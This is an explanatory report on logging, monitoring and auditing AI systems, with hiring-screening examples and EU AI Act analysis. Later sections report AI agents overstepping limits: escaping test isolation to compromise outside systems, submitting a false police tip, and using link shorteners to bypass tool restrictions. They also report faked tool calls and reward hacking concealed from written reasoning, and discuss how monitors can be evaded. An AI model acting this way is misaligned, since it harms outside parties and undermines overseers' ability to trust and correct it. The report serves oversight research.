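| Entry number | 90817 | Whether entries are missing from the sequence |
| Time | 2028-04-11, 14:02:07, UTC+2 | When the system scored the application |
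| Event | Application scored | What kind of event this was |
| Source | Scoring service, retailer's account | Which component acted, and for which customer |
| Application | 4471 | Which applicant, if the retailer still has the key |
| Input | Fingerprint of the CV file | Whether a CV produced later is the same file |
| Linked entry | 90816: text extraction, 2 pages in, 1 page out | That the model never saw the second page |
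| Model version | 3.1 | Which model produced the score |
| Output | 62 | What the model returned |
| Cut-off | 70, set by the head of recruitment on 3 January | Which threshold applied, and who chose it |
| Outcome | Rejected, email queued | What the retailer did with the score |
| Human reviewer | None | That nobody looked at the application first |
| Severity | Normal | That the software noticed nothing wrong |

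The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Checking that nobody has altered the log itself is a separate problem for an auditor.

If the applicant complains in May, this entry shows that the retailer applied its cut-off correctly, that no recruiter read the application, and that the system lost half the CV. The missing half may be enough to decide the complaint.

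Other questions need material that the log does not contain. To find out whether the complete CV would have passed, or whether the previous version of the model would have scored it higher, an auditor must run the CV through a working copy of the model. The auditor can use a fingerprint to identify a CV but not to reconstruct it, and the six-month rule applies to logs, not to old models. The retailer could store every CV in the log, but it would then be keeping a large archive of personal data, which data protection law restricts.

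The entry also can't show why the score was 62, because it records only the input and the output. A single entry can't reveal discrimination, and even a full set of entries like this one couldn't reveal age discrimination, because they have no age field.

No log of the screening could also show whether the retailer was wrong to reject this person, because the retailer never hired the applicant and has no job performance to compare with the score. If it hires only people who score 70 or more, it can learn that some of them perform badly, but not that some of the people it rejected would have done well. It would have to interview or hire a few low scorers to find out.

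### The recorder in automated vehicles

Vehicle regulators have already written a short, fixed list of events that an automated driving system must record. UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that can keep to their lane and control their speed without the driver's help, and requires each one to carry a recorder called a data storage system for automated driving. The events it must record include the system switching on or off, a request for the driver to take over, the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre, a detected collision and a severe failure.

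For each event, the recorder stores a marker that it occurred, the reason if there is one, the date, and the time to within a second. An investigator must also be able to identify the software version that was running. The manufacturer must protect the data against manipulation and make them readable through a standard interface. The data must also survive a crash of a specified severity. When the memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest ones.

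The list of required fields can be short because it only has to establish whether the car or the human was driving. After a collision, the police, an insurer and the manufacturer may all need to know this, and they need the information in the same form from every make of car. The regulation derives its fields from that question. Article 12 names broad purposes and lets each provider decide which questions to answer and which fields to record, so the logs of two competing hiring systems may not be comparable.

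The comparison is limited because a driver takes over a car at a distinct moment, whereas nobody can point to the second at which a hiring system became unfair. The vehicle recorder can show that the system asked the driver to take over at 14:02:07, but not what the cameras saw or why the software braked, so investigators need other data to reconstruct a crash. Still, the recorder shows that regulators can set a minimum without claiming that it will answer every question. For hiring, the minimum might be the model version, score, cut-off, outcome and human reviewer for every application, including the rejected ones.

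### What monitoring adds

Someone also has to review the recorded evidence. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on its system's performance "actively and systematically" for as long as the system is in use (European Commission, *Article 72*). The provider must use this data to evaluate the system's "continuous compliance" with the requirements for high-risk systems. Where relevant, the provider must also study how its system interacts with other AI systems, which in hiring could include the chatbots that applicants use to write their CVs.

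The provider bases its monitoring on a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The original Act empowered the Commission to impose a template for this plan. The 2026 amendments replaced that power with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Lawmakers wanted to let providers fit monitoring to their own organisation, but this will make the plans harder to compare.

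Getting the data is a bigger difficulty, because under Article 72 deployers "may" provide them, and under Article 26 they inform the provider "where relevant". If the retailer does not share its hiring results, the provider can see how scores are distributed but not what happened to the applicants. A provider that wants to monitor properly should probably require data sharing in the sales contract.

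One common form of monitoring is drift detection. The software compares recent data with a reference period and raises an alarm if they differ too much. Credit scorers often use the population stability index for this. They divide the scores into bands and compare e, the share of cases in a band during the reference period, with a, the share now:

index = sum over all bands of (a − e) × ln(a / e)

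The index is zero if nothing has changed. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 needs no action and one above 0.25 signals a major shift.

In January, 370 of the retailer's 1,250 applicants passed the screening, or 29.6%. In April, after the update, 350 of 1,250 passed, or 28%. With two bands, pass and fail, the index is about 0.001, too low to trigger an alert. Yet over the same period the pass rate of applicants aged 50 and over fell from 28% to 20%. Because they are a minority of applicants, this drop has little effect on the overall rate.

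Calculating the index for older applicants alone gives about 0.035, still well below the threshold, yet the system fails the four-fifths rule in April. The drift detector is working correctly, but it measures how much a distribution has moved since January, whereas the four-fifths rule measures how far apart two groups are now. A provider therefore cannot use its drift alarm to show that it treats applicants fairly.

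A provider could instead compute the legal criterion continuously from production data, much as an engineer monitors a server's error rate. The ISO/IEC draft describes a similar role for logs, which should help assess whether a system continues to meet requirements such as accuracy, robustness and privacy. The advantage is speed, since a weekly ratio of pass rates might have alerted the provider in April.

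This works best for criteria that a program can count, but many requirements call for judgement. Suppose version 3.1 also writes recruiters a short note about each applicant, and the notes may refer only to job-related qualities. The provider doesn't have the staff to read thousands of notes a week, so it uses a second language model to judge them. Different models can judge the same note differently, and these differences are easy to overlook.

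Suppose two judges examine the same 1,000 notes. Judge A flags 40 as improper and judge B flags 60, but only 20 notes are on both lists. They agree on those 20 and on the 920 that neither flags, so they agree 94% of the time. Most notes are unobjectionable, so even two judges who flagged notes at random at these rates would agree about 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance, divides the judges' improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible. Here it is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

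If the provider's limit is 5% improper notes, the system complies according to judge A (4%) but not according to judge B (6%). The provider could therefore turn a breach into compliance by switching judges, without changing the screening system. To guard against this, the provider would need to have people check a random sample of the notes, including ones that neither judge flagged, and log the judge's version with each verdict.

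## Can an AI agent's records show what it did and why?

When a screening model scores a CV, one log entry can record most of what happened. An AI agent works through a task in many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as search engines, databases and email. It may also hand parts of the task to other agents, so an investigator has to reconstruct a chain of decisions, and often no single company has a record of the whole chain.

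Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, describes how agents spread the decision, the evidence and the responsibility across several components and companies. Solozobov scored four kinds of system on six types of evidence, including the context of a decision, its logic and any human override. A system that follows fixed written rules supplies five of the six by design, while an agentic system fully supplies none. The scores come from analysis, not measurements of working systems, and a company that ran all its own agents could probably supply at least one type in full. The evidence is hardest to supply when work passes from one company to another.

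### One task, two agents and a tool

Suppose the provider of the screening system replaces its model with a screening agent, and the retailer wants warehouse staff who can drive a forklift. Anna-Maria Kowalska lists a forklift licence in application 5120. The screening agent asks another company's verification agent to confirm it. That agent searches a public licence register for "Anna Kowalska", but the register lists her under her full name.

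| Time | Event | Who holds the record | What that record lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:15:02 | The screening agent asks for a licence check | Provider | What the verification agent did with the request |
| 10:15:04 | The verification agent searches for "Anna Kowalska" | Checking company | Which job application the check was for |
| 10:15:05 | The register returns no match | Register operator | Whose request prompted the search |
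| 10:15:06 | The verification agent replies "licence not confirmed" | Checking company and provider | Whether the register had no match, listed an expired licence or was offline |
| 10:15:09 | The screening agent gives a score of 58 | Provider | How much the reply lowered the score |
| 10:15:11 | The system emails a rejection | Retailer | Everything before the score |

The first gap in the records is between the provider and the checking company. The provider's log looks normal because it shows the agent asking a question, receiving an answer and scoring the application. Only the checking company's log contains the shortened name. An investigator could try to match the two logs by time, but if the checking company ran 30 searches in the same second, the timestamps would not identify the right one. The AI Act's duty to hand over logs may not help, since it covers only logs that the provider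 controls.

Tracing lets a company match its own records by passing a trace number along with every request. Two companies can do the same if the company receiving the request accepts the number, stores it and later hands over its part of the trace.

Even in a perfectly linked trace, the phrase "licence not confirmed" would omit the reason for the failure, and no entry would show how the reply affected the score.

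### Agent identifiers and activity logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier is attached to an agent's actions so that others can see they are dealing with an agent, and possibly which one and who is responsible for it. An activity log records the agent's inputs and outputs, including its use of tools. In the licence check, the register operator would have known from an identifier whose agent was searching, and an activity log would have preserved the search terms. The paper also considers how such records could affect privacy and the concentration of power.

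Engineers have since built parts of this. Naik and colleagues describe shared naming conventions that use the same label in every trace for items such as the prompt and the number of tokens (the chunks of text a model processes). An investigator can then compare the provider's records with the checking company's, though the conventions don't require either company to release anything.

In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026), who work for the software tools company JFrog, propose a log format for agents that write software. Each session log records timed events, such as prompts, written reasoning and tool calls. When the agents finish a change to the code, the system signs a statement that lists the sessions that produced the change and names an accountable owner. The format requires a session number and event times, but the agent's identity, the model and the number of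 any parent session are optional. A valid log could therefore omit much of what an investigator of application 5120 would most need. Kainan and Hershman do not report how the format performs in use.

It also matters who writes the log. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped isolation during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kainan and Hershman report that an independent review found faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and they recommend keeping logs out of the agent's reach. For the same reason, the register operator's list of searches is better evidence of a search than the verification agent's own account.

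Some agents run on personal computers, where no provider holds a log. Kowalska might have used one to fill in her application. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) argues that people are entitled to a complete record of what agents do on their own hardware. Zhang's prototype processed actions with a median delay of under 1.3 milliseconds, so speed need not be an obstacle. But the record would stay on Kowalska's laptop, and an investigator would see it only if she handed it over or the law compelled her to.

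### When a complete log cannot support a finding

Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that even if every company kept a complete log and linked it to the others, the linked logs might still fail to establish a legally relevant fact. The argument concerns yes-or-no findings about particular events. To support such a finding, a record must place the events in the relevant legal category and show the relation between them that the finding depends on.

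In Janssen's example, agent A may read confidential, market-moving documents, and agent B, in the same organisation, may send messages to a trading desk. The log shows that A opened a document and that B later sent a message, and the access rules permitted both. The organisation has a problem only if information from the document reached the message. The log doesn't record whether it did, and more entries of the same kind would not help. An investigator needs a record of the material B drew on, along with labels marking the document as confidential and the desk as barred from seeing it.

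Computer scientists say a system has strict separation, or noninterference, if B's messages would be the same whatever the confidential document contained. An ordinary log can't show whether this is true, because the definition compares possible runs of the system and the log covers only one run, with one version of the document. One practical substitute is to label the confidential data and track the label as the data move, but this works only where the software can detect the movement. The label may be lost when an agent summarizes the data or a person copies a figure from one screen to another.

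The same problem arises in hiring. The log entry for application 4471 read "Human reviewer: none", which shows that nobody looked at the application but not whether anybody could have stopped the rejection. The second question matters because the AI Act also requires high-risk systems to allow human oversight. The answer depends on who had the authority to intervene and how much time they had. In Kowalska's case, two seconds passed between the score and the email. If the log also showed that only the head of recruitment could cancel an email, and that the system did not notify them until that evening, it would establish that nobody could have stopped the rejection.

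Janssen's criterion is partly true by definition, since a record that leaves out a fact cannot establish it. The criterion also tests only what the record can prove by itself, while investigators have other evidence and can, for example, ask the head of recruitment. It is more useful at the design stage, when a provider can list the findings a regulator may need and check whether the log would support each one.

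Whether real logs often fall short is an empirical question. Janssen has planned an experiment in which three panels of experts judge the same cases using a plain log, a log with links between events, or a log with both links and legal labels. The report gives no results and leaves out statistical questions such as discrimination.

### Which step made the difference?

Kowalska will want to know whether she missed out on the interview because the licence search failed, since the screening agent might have scored her 58 even if the search had worked. Causal attribution tries to answer such questions by re-running a task with one step changed. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows that the answer depends on how the investigator re-runs the task.

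Mahale built an artificial chain of four steps in which the true causes are known. A retrieval step produces a value r, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A later step acts on r and produces s, which equals r with probability 0.9 and 1 − r otherwise. The outcome is y = (r + s) / 2. The other two steps, one before the retrieval and one after it, affect nothing. In the run under investigation, r and s are both 1, so y is 1.

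An investigator can measure a step's effect by redoing it and rerunning everything after it. Redoing the retrieval lowers the average outcome to 0.5, an effect of −0.5. But redoing the idle first step has the same effect, because the retrieval comes later and is rerun too. The method therefore makes a step that did nothing look as important as the step that decided the outcome.

The investigator can avoid this by reusing the original random draws for all later steps. The idle step then has an effect of exactly 0, and the retrieval's effect is still −0.5. But an effect of 0 doesn't prove that a step was idle. Suppose the acting step reversed the value in the original run, so r was 1, s was 0 and y was 0.5. If the investigator changes r to 0, the same random draw reverses this value too, so s becomes 1 and y is still 0.5. The retrieval influenced the outcome in two ways that cancelled out.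 This happens in about one run in ten.

The question of which step mattered is also ambiguous. Mahale compared two rules on 60 runs of the chain. One rule, designed to find the point where the outcome became fixed, selected the acting step in every run. The other, designed to find the step with the largest effect, selected the retrieval in 52 runs. In Kowalska's case, the outcome might have become fixed when the agent scored her application, while the register search had the largest effect. A provider that blames one step needs to state whether it means the step where the outcome became fixed or the step with the largest effect.

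To re-run a task with only one step changed, an investigator needs the model versions, the replies from every tool and the random draws. Searching the register again could return a different reply from the stored one, because the entry may have been corrected since April. Reusing the random seed may not reproduce the original output either, because servers process requests in batches and the other requests in a batch can slightly alter the arithmetic.

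Mahale planned an experiment on a real system but did not run it, so these results show that the methods can mislead, but not how often they do in practice. Still, if they can mislead on four steps with known causes, there is reason to be cautious about an attribution for a real agent.

The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. Mahale points out that this right has applied since August 2026, well before the postponed logging duties that could support an explanation. This right and the duty to monitor systems after sale may both have little practical effect on hiring until the logging duties start.

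### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text can supply the reasons that a log of actions lacks. Suppose the screening agent wrote that Kowalska's licence was unconfirmed and that she had qualified in 1985, so she would probably retire soon and should get a low score. An investigator would then have direct evidence that her age counted against her, which pass rates cannot provide for one person. Companies already use this kind of evidence. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one AI agent to monitor another by reviewing both its actions and its reasoning.

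But the model that makes the decision also writes the reasoning, and it may leave out factors that influenced the decision. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) addresses this problem, known as unfaithfulness. Researchers can test for it by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. Kowalska's age may have lowered her score even if the screening agent's reasoning never refers to it.

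Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Taking a shortcut, which researchers call reward hacking, means getting a good grade without properly doing the task. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the main results. During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

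A monitor that counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. However, the 61% fall refers to how often the terms appeared, and the model still mentioned 63.6% of its shortcuts at the end.

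Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 100 of 1,000 tasks and never mentions one that it did not take. At the initial rate, 911 records would contain no mention of a shortcut, and 11 of those would conceal one. At the final rate, 936 would contain no mention, and 36 of those would conceal one. An investigator reading a record with no mention of a shortcut would therefore be about three times as likely to be misled at the final rate.

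The penalty in Google's training run was accidental, but a badly designed rule could give companies a reason to impose one deliberately. If a regulator fined a provider whenever an agent's reasoning mentioned age, the cheapest way to avoid the fine would be to train the agent not to mention it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the training run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

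Requiring companies to store a model's reasoning is easier to defend than requiring them to keep bad content out of it. Stored reasoning that describes taking a shortcut is strong evidence that the model took one, but reasoning that doesn't mention one is only weak evidence that it didn't. A rule could therefore require developers to disclose whether they trained on the reasoning and to measure how often their models omit known shortcuts from it. The rule would also have to cover whichever company holds the full reasoning. If the screening provider rents its model, that may be the model's developer, which may pass on only a summary.

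Requiring reasoning to stay readable is harder. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests that developers might give up a slight gain in capability to avoid making reasoning much less legible. But developers may also want to use process supervision, which means grading a model's reasoning as well as its answer. This may make models safer, and the brief says it could be the right choice even if it makes the reasoning less useful to monitors. A ban on training the reasoning would preserve evidence, but it would also rule out a method that may improve safety.

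Regulators also can't assume that today's level of readability will last. AISI's pre-release testing indicates that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark for it did not exist yet.

### Records that Anthropic read late

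*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, treats incident investigation as part of oversight, alongside audits before deployment and monitoring during use. Records help with monitoring only if somebody reads them in time. Anthropic's model Claude submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July 2026, according to Wilson's *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder* (2026). A filter caught the tip before it reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October. That was 81 days after the submission, though the dates do not show when Anthropic noticed it. An agent identifier on the form could have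 shown the police in July where the tip came from, if someone had looked in the spam folder.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) appeared two days after the notification. It reports that, besides submitting a sensitive form, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Link shortening can make an accurate log misleading, because a log of requested addresses would contain the short link and not the site behind it. Anthropic said that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It withheld the names of the organisations involved and some details, partly at their request, so outsiders can do little to check its account.

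When Anthropic investigates what a model did, its main evidence is its transcripts, the stored records of each session. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how hard these are to search. In July the company disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. An AI agent had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which staff came across in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator. They included a fourth case, from January. A company that deleted its logs after six months, the minimum retention period under the AI Act, could have lost the evidence of that case before August.

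Anthropic next searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. Reading each for one minute would take a person about 77 years of full-time work, so a company with this many records has to rely on software to read them, and people never see what it misses. The search found no other cases as severe or worse, but it did not rule out milder ones. Anthropic considers the actions it reported in October significantly less severe.

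The transcripts can also provide evidence of intent. In the cybersecurity tests, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. A log of network traffic alone would look like a deliberate attack on a real company. The instructions show that Claude could have believed the target was simulated, although they do not prove what it inferred once it was connected.

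Anthropic has since started using a classifier to check some actions before they happen, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. If a model aggressively probes a test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Automated monitors also reviewed transcripts from recent internal tests and found configuration mistakes that models had used, though none compromised outside systems. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. That change does not apply to Claude's internal use outside evaluations, which the October report also covers.

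## How much access does an auditor need?

When Anthropic investigated what Claude had done, it searched its own transcripts and chose which details to publish. An outside auditor could check such an account only as far as the company gave them access to its systems, records and staff. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access by what each lets an auditor do.

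With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and see outputs. In the hiring example, the auditor could submit invented applications, read the scores, compare the pass rates of different groups, and try strange CVs to see whether the system breaks.

Grey-box access adds a limited view of the system's internals, such as the probabilities behind an output. Suppose the screening model labels each of an applicant's past jobs as relevant or irrelevant before it calculates a score. The label "relevant" looks the same whether the model gave it a probability of 51% or 99%, but an auditor who sees the probabilities can tell which labels a small change to the CV might flip.

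White-box access lets the auditor see the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input. The auditor can also calculate gradients, which show how a tiny change in each part of the input would change the score, and use them to search for CVs that produce wrong scores instead of guessing. The auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to see whether an ability the developer suppressed comes back.

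Outside-the-box access covers documents, training data, source code, internal test results and staff. It might reveal that the provider trained the screening model on the past decisions of a company that rarely hired anyone over 50, which an auditor might never discover from the model's weights alone. It can't replace access to the model, though, because an auditor with every document might still never see a score the model produces.

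### Why black-box access may not be enough

An auditor can't test every possible CV. If the system correctly handles 1,000 randomly chosen applications, the auditor can be 95% confident only that it fails on fewer than about 0.3% of similar applications. For an employer that receives 200,000 applications a year, that could still mean almost 600 failures. Random testing is even less effective at finding a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone has planted. If the model gives top marks to any CV containing a particular odd phrase, the auditor will probably never test a CV that contains it.

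Casper and colleagues also point out that a black-box auditor cannot examine the parts of a system separately. Suppose the screening model marks down older applicants, and the provider adds a filter that raises their scores. The pass rates look equal, so the auditor finds nothing wrong, but the bias returns if a customer switches off the filter. A developer that knows which tests are coming can also adjust the outputs for those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

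Examining a model's internals can provide evidence that a problem is absent, which is hard to get from sample outputs. Casper and colleagues consider an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. The auditor can find pandering by reading conversations, but a few hundred good answers don't prove that the chatbot will never do it. If a classifier could not tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not adapt to the claim.

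An auditor could use the same approach to test whether the screening model represents age. But a negative result might mean only that the auditor's classifier was too weak. A positive result would show that the model represents age, but not that age affects the score. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect.

Casper and colleagues' case for outside-the-box access is stronger, because researchers who examined widely used training sets have already found hateful and child-abuse-related material that others had overlooked. Casper and colleagues also warn that a weak audit can be worse than none if it gives the public unjustified confidence and discourages closer scrutiny.

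### The case for black-box access as a minimum

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) ask what access an auditor needs for an audit to be meaningful. They compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's structure before training and the finished model. Only the finished model gives direct evidence about the system that people will encounter.

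Developers can train very different models on the same data. Two screening models might learn from the same 50,000 past hiring decisions and be equally accurate overall, yet only one might penalise a gap in employment. An auditor who read all 50,000 decisions could not tell which model a retailer had bought, but could find out by submitting a few CVs with and without a gap.

Cen and Alur still see value in the other kinds of access. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. In 2019, the company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. A whistleblower made the finding public in 2021. An auditor who had read the formula early could have asked Facebook to justify the weighting, but could have seen its effect only by examining the posts that people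 saw.

Black-box access also has practical advantages. It exposes less of the provider's technology, and an auditor can use the same test on competing products and repeat it after every update. Auditors can also test situations that have not yet occurred. To test a human hiring committee this way, an auditor would have to assemble everyone involved and ask them to judge invented applications, and they might behave better than usual because they knew about the test.

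Current language models can have this last problem too, although Cen and Alur say that software does not and that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system behaves in practice. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports an experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit research lab, kept the tasks the same and varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI lab. The guarantee also fails if the provider connects the auditor to a different model from the one its customers use.

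The two papers are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access cannot show what developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful. They disagree about how much more access auditors should normally get. Casper and colleagues want white-box and outside-the-box access wherever the stakes call for close scrutiny. Cen and Alur think access to the whole development process is often unnecessary, partly because an audit tailored to every system would not scale. Cen and Alur's position suits a market with hundreds of hiring tools, while Casper and colleagues' position suits a handful of companies whose models could do serious harm.

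### An audit as a hypothesis test

To decide how much evidence an audit needs, Cen and Alur treat it as a statistical hypothesis test. They express a rule as a quantity g(f), calculated for a system f, and the system complies if g(f) is zero or less. If a rule allows the pass rates of two groups to differ by at most η, then

g(f) = |pass rate of group 1 − pass rate of group 2| − η

The auditor starts from a presumption, called the null hypothesis, and rejects it only when the evidence would be unlikely if the presumption were true.

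Suppose the auditor presumes that men and women pass the screening at the same rate, so η is zero, and sends in 1,000 test applications from each group. The system passes 200 of the men (20%) and 160 of the women (16%). If the true rates were equal, the best estimate of both would be 18%, and the standard error of the gap, a measure of how much it varies by chance, would be

√(0.18 × 0.82 × (1/1000 + 1/1000)) ≈ 0.017

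The observed gap of 0.04 is about 2.3 standard errors (z ≈ 2.3). Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 2% of the time (p ≈ 0.02). This is below the usual 5% threshold, so the auditor rejects the presumption that the rates are equal and reports that they differ.

Now suppose the provider allows only 200 applications per group, and the same system passes 40 men and 32 women. The rates are still 20% and 16%, but the standard error is now about 0.038, so z is about 1.0 and p about 0.30. With so few queries, the auditor can't rule out chance and has to report no significant difference.

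If the true rates for two groups are 20% and 16%, an auditor with 200 applications per group will detect the gap about 18% of the time. This rises to about 64% with 1,000 applications per group, and reaching 80% takes roughly 1,450. A law that guarantees black-box access but not enough queries may therefore achieve very little.

Well-chosen queries can partly make up for a low query limit. Suppose the auditor takes 200 CVs and submits each one twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's. The system passes 40 under the man's name and 32 under the woman's, as before. Now the auditor can also see that 10 CVs passed only under the man's name and 2 only under the woman's. If the name made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The effect is now statistically significant, with the same 400 queries that were too few before.

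The paired test, however, measures only the effect of the name. It would miss a penalty for part-time work, which might reduce women's pass rate even if the model ignored names.

Statistical significance also doesn't establish that a system breaks the law. The system that failed the test with 1,000 applications per group would barely satisfy the four-fifths rule, because a pass rate of 16% is exactly 80% of 20%. An auditor who tests many rules will also raise false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the 5% threshold, a system that complies with all 20 rules has a 64% chance of failing at least one.

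### Who has to prove what?

When the evidence is inconclusive, the auditor's starting presumption determines whether the system passes. Suppose the rule allows a gap of up to five percentage points, and the auditor again observes a gap of four points with 1,000 applications per group. If the auditor presumes compliance, the system passes because the data don't contradict that presumption. If the auditor presumes a violation, the provider has to show that the true gap is below five points. The system then fails because the observed gap is only about 0.6 standard errors below the limit, which is far too little to show this.

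At the same pass rates, the provider would need about 8,000 applications per group to overturn a presumption of violation. It would therefore have a reason to offer the auditor more queries, whereas under a presumption of compliance it gains by offering as few as possible.

Cen and Alur find this ambiguity in a New York City law on hiring tools, whose rules refer to statistically significant audits without specifying whether auditors should presume compliance or noncompliance. An auditor who presumes compliance can never produce a statistically significant finding that a system complies, because the test can only reject that presumption or fail to reject it.

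### When does deeper access help?

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how far queries can replace access to a model's internals. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job. They varied the number of queries, the size of the probe and how many of the model's layers it could access, counting back from the output.

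One task was to estimate the gap between two groups' average results, using 1,650 small models with known gaps. Access to more layers reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, where gaps can range from 0 to 1. With reasonably large probes, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. This makes sense because the gap is a property of a model's outputs.

Another task was to detect when a developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. For example, the screening provider might return a younger applicant's score for an older applicant's CV. Goyal and colleagues measured success on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the model's yes-or-no answers stayed at about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries. Access to all the layers raised the average to roughly 0.7.

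Goyal and colleagues also tested whether probes could detect lies by four large language models. Probes trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to the models' internals scored 0.90 on average. With access to one internal layer, the average was 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. But even with full access and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 when the probes were tested on kinds of lies that weren't in their training data. More data often made this worse, perhaps because the probes learned details specific to the lies they were trained on.

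The models in the first two experiments had only five inputs each, so the exact figures will not apply to a system that reads CVs. Goyal and colleagues also knew the right answers in advance, which a real auditor does not. Still, the results suggest that access should depend on the complaint. A regulator investigating unequal pass rates should insist on being allowed many queries, and one that suspects the provider of faking its answers needs access to the model's internals.

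Time and freedom to ask questions matter too. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, three researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues describe this as the only external investigation. The researchers could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

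### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers, based on the auditor's access, time and methods. A higher level means more confidence in the auditor's conclusion, even if the conclusion is that a company's safeguards are poor.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
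|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | At least several months | Several years for the lead auditor | Continuous |
| Access, added to that of lower levels | Queries to several versions of a system, with output probabilities and written reasoning; a few internal documents | Grey-box access; sample logs; records of computing use; safety documents; interviews across the company | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Tamper-evident records across all infrastructure; short-notice inspections of sites |
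| Main methods | Private tests for dangerous abilities; limited attempts to break safeguards | Repeating some of the company's tests; checking that the audited model is the deployed one | Constant automated monitoring; reviewing major decisions as the company makes them | Hardware checks; several independent teams; rewards for whistleblowers |
| Can detect | Dangers that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
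| Cannot detect | Intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Entirely new methods of evasion |
| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Possibly several million dollars a year | Possibly several million dollars a year |
| Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 | Already feasible | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

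Brundage and colleagues report "very high uncertainty" about the costs. They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

The levels differ most in how much the auditor relies on the company's word. An AAL-1 auditor largely accepts what the company says about itself and might conclude that three weeks of tests found no evidence of a particular danger. An AAL-2 auditor might repeat the company's own tests and confirm that it followed its release procedure. Auditors at both levels assume that the company is not actively deceiving them.

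The higher levels also cover more of the company. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit of one model can still mislead people about the company, because the company may also run a riskier model internally or change a safety filter after the audit. The screening provider could cause the same confusion by commissioning an audit of its standard product while the retailer uses a customised version.

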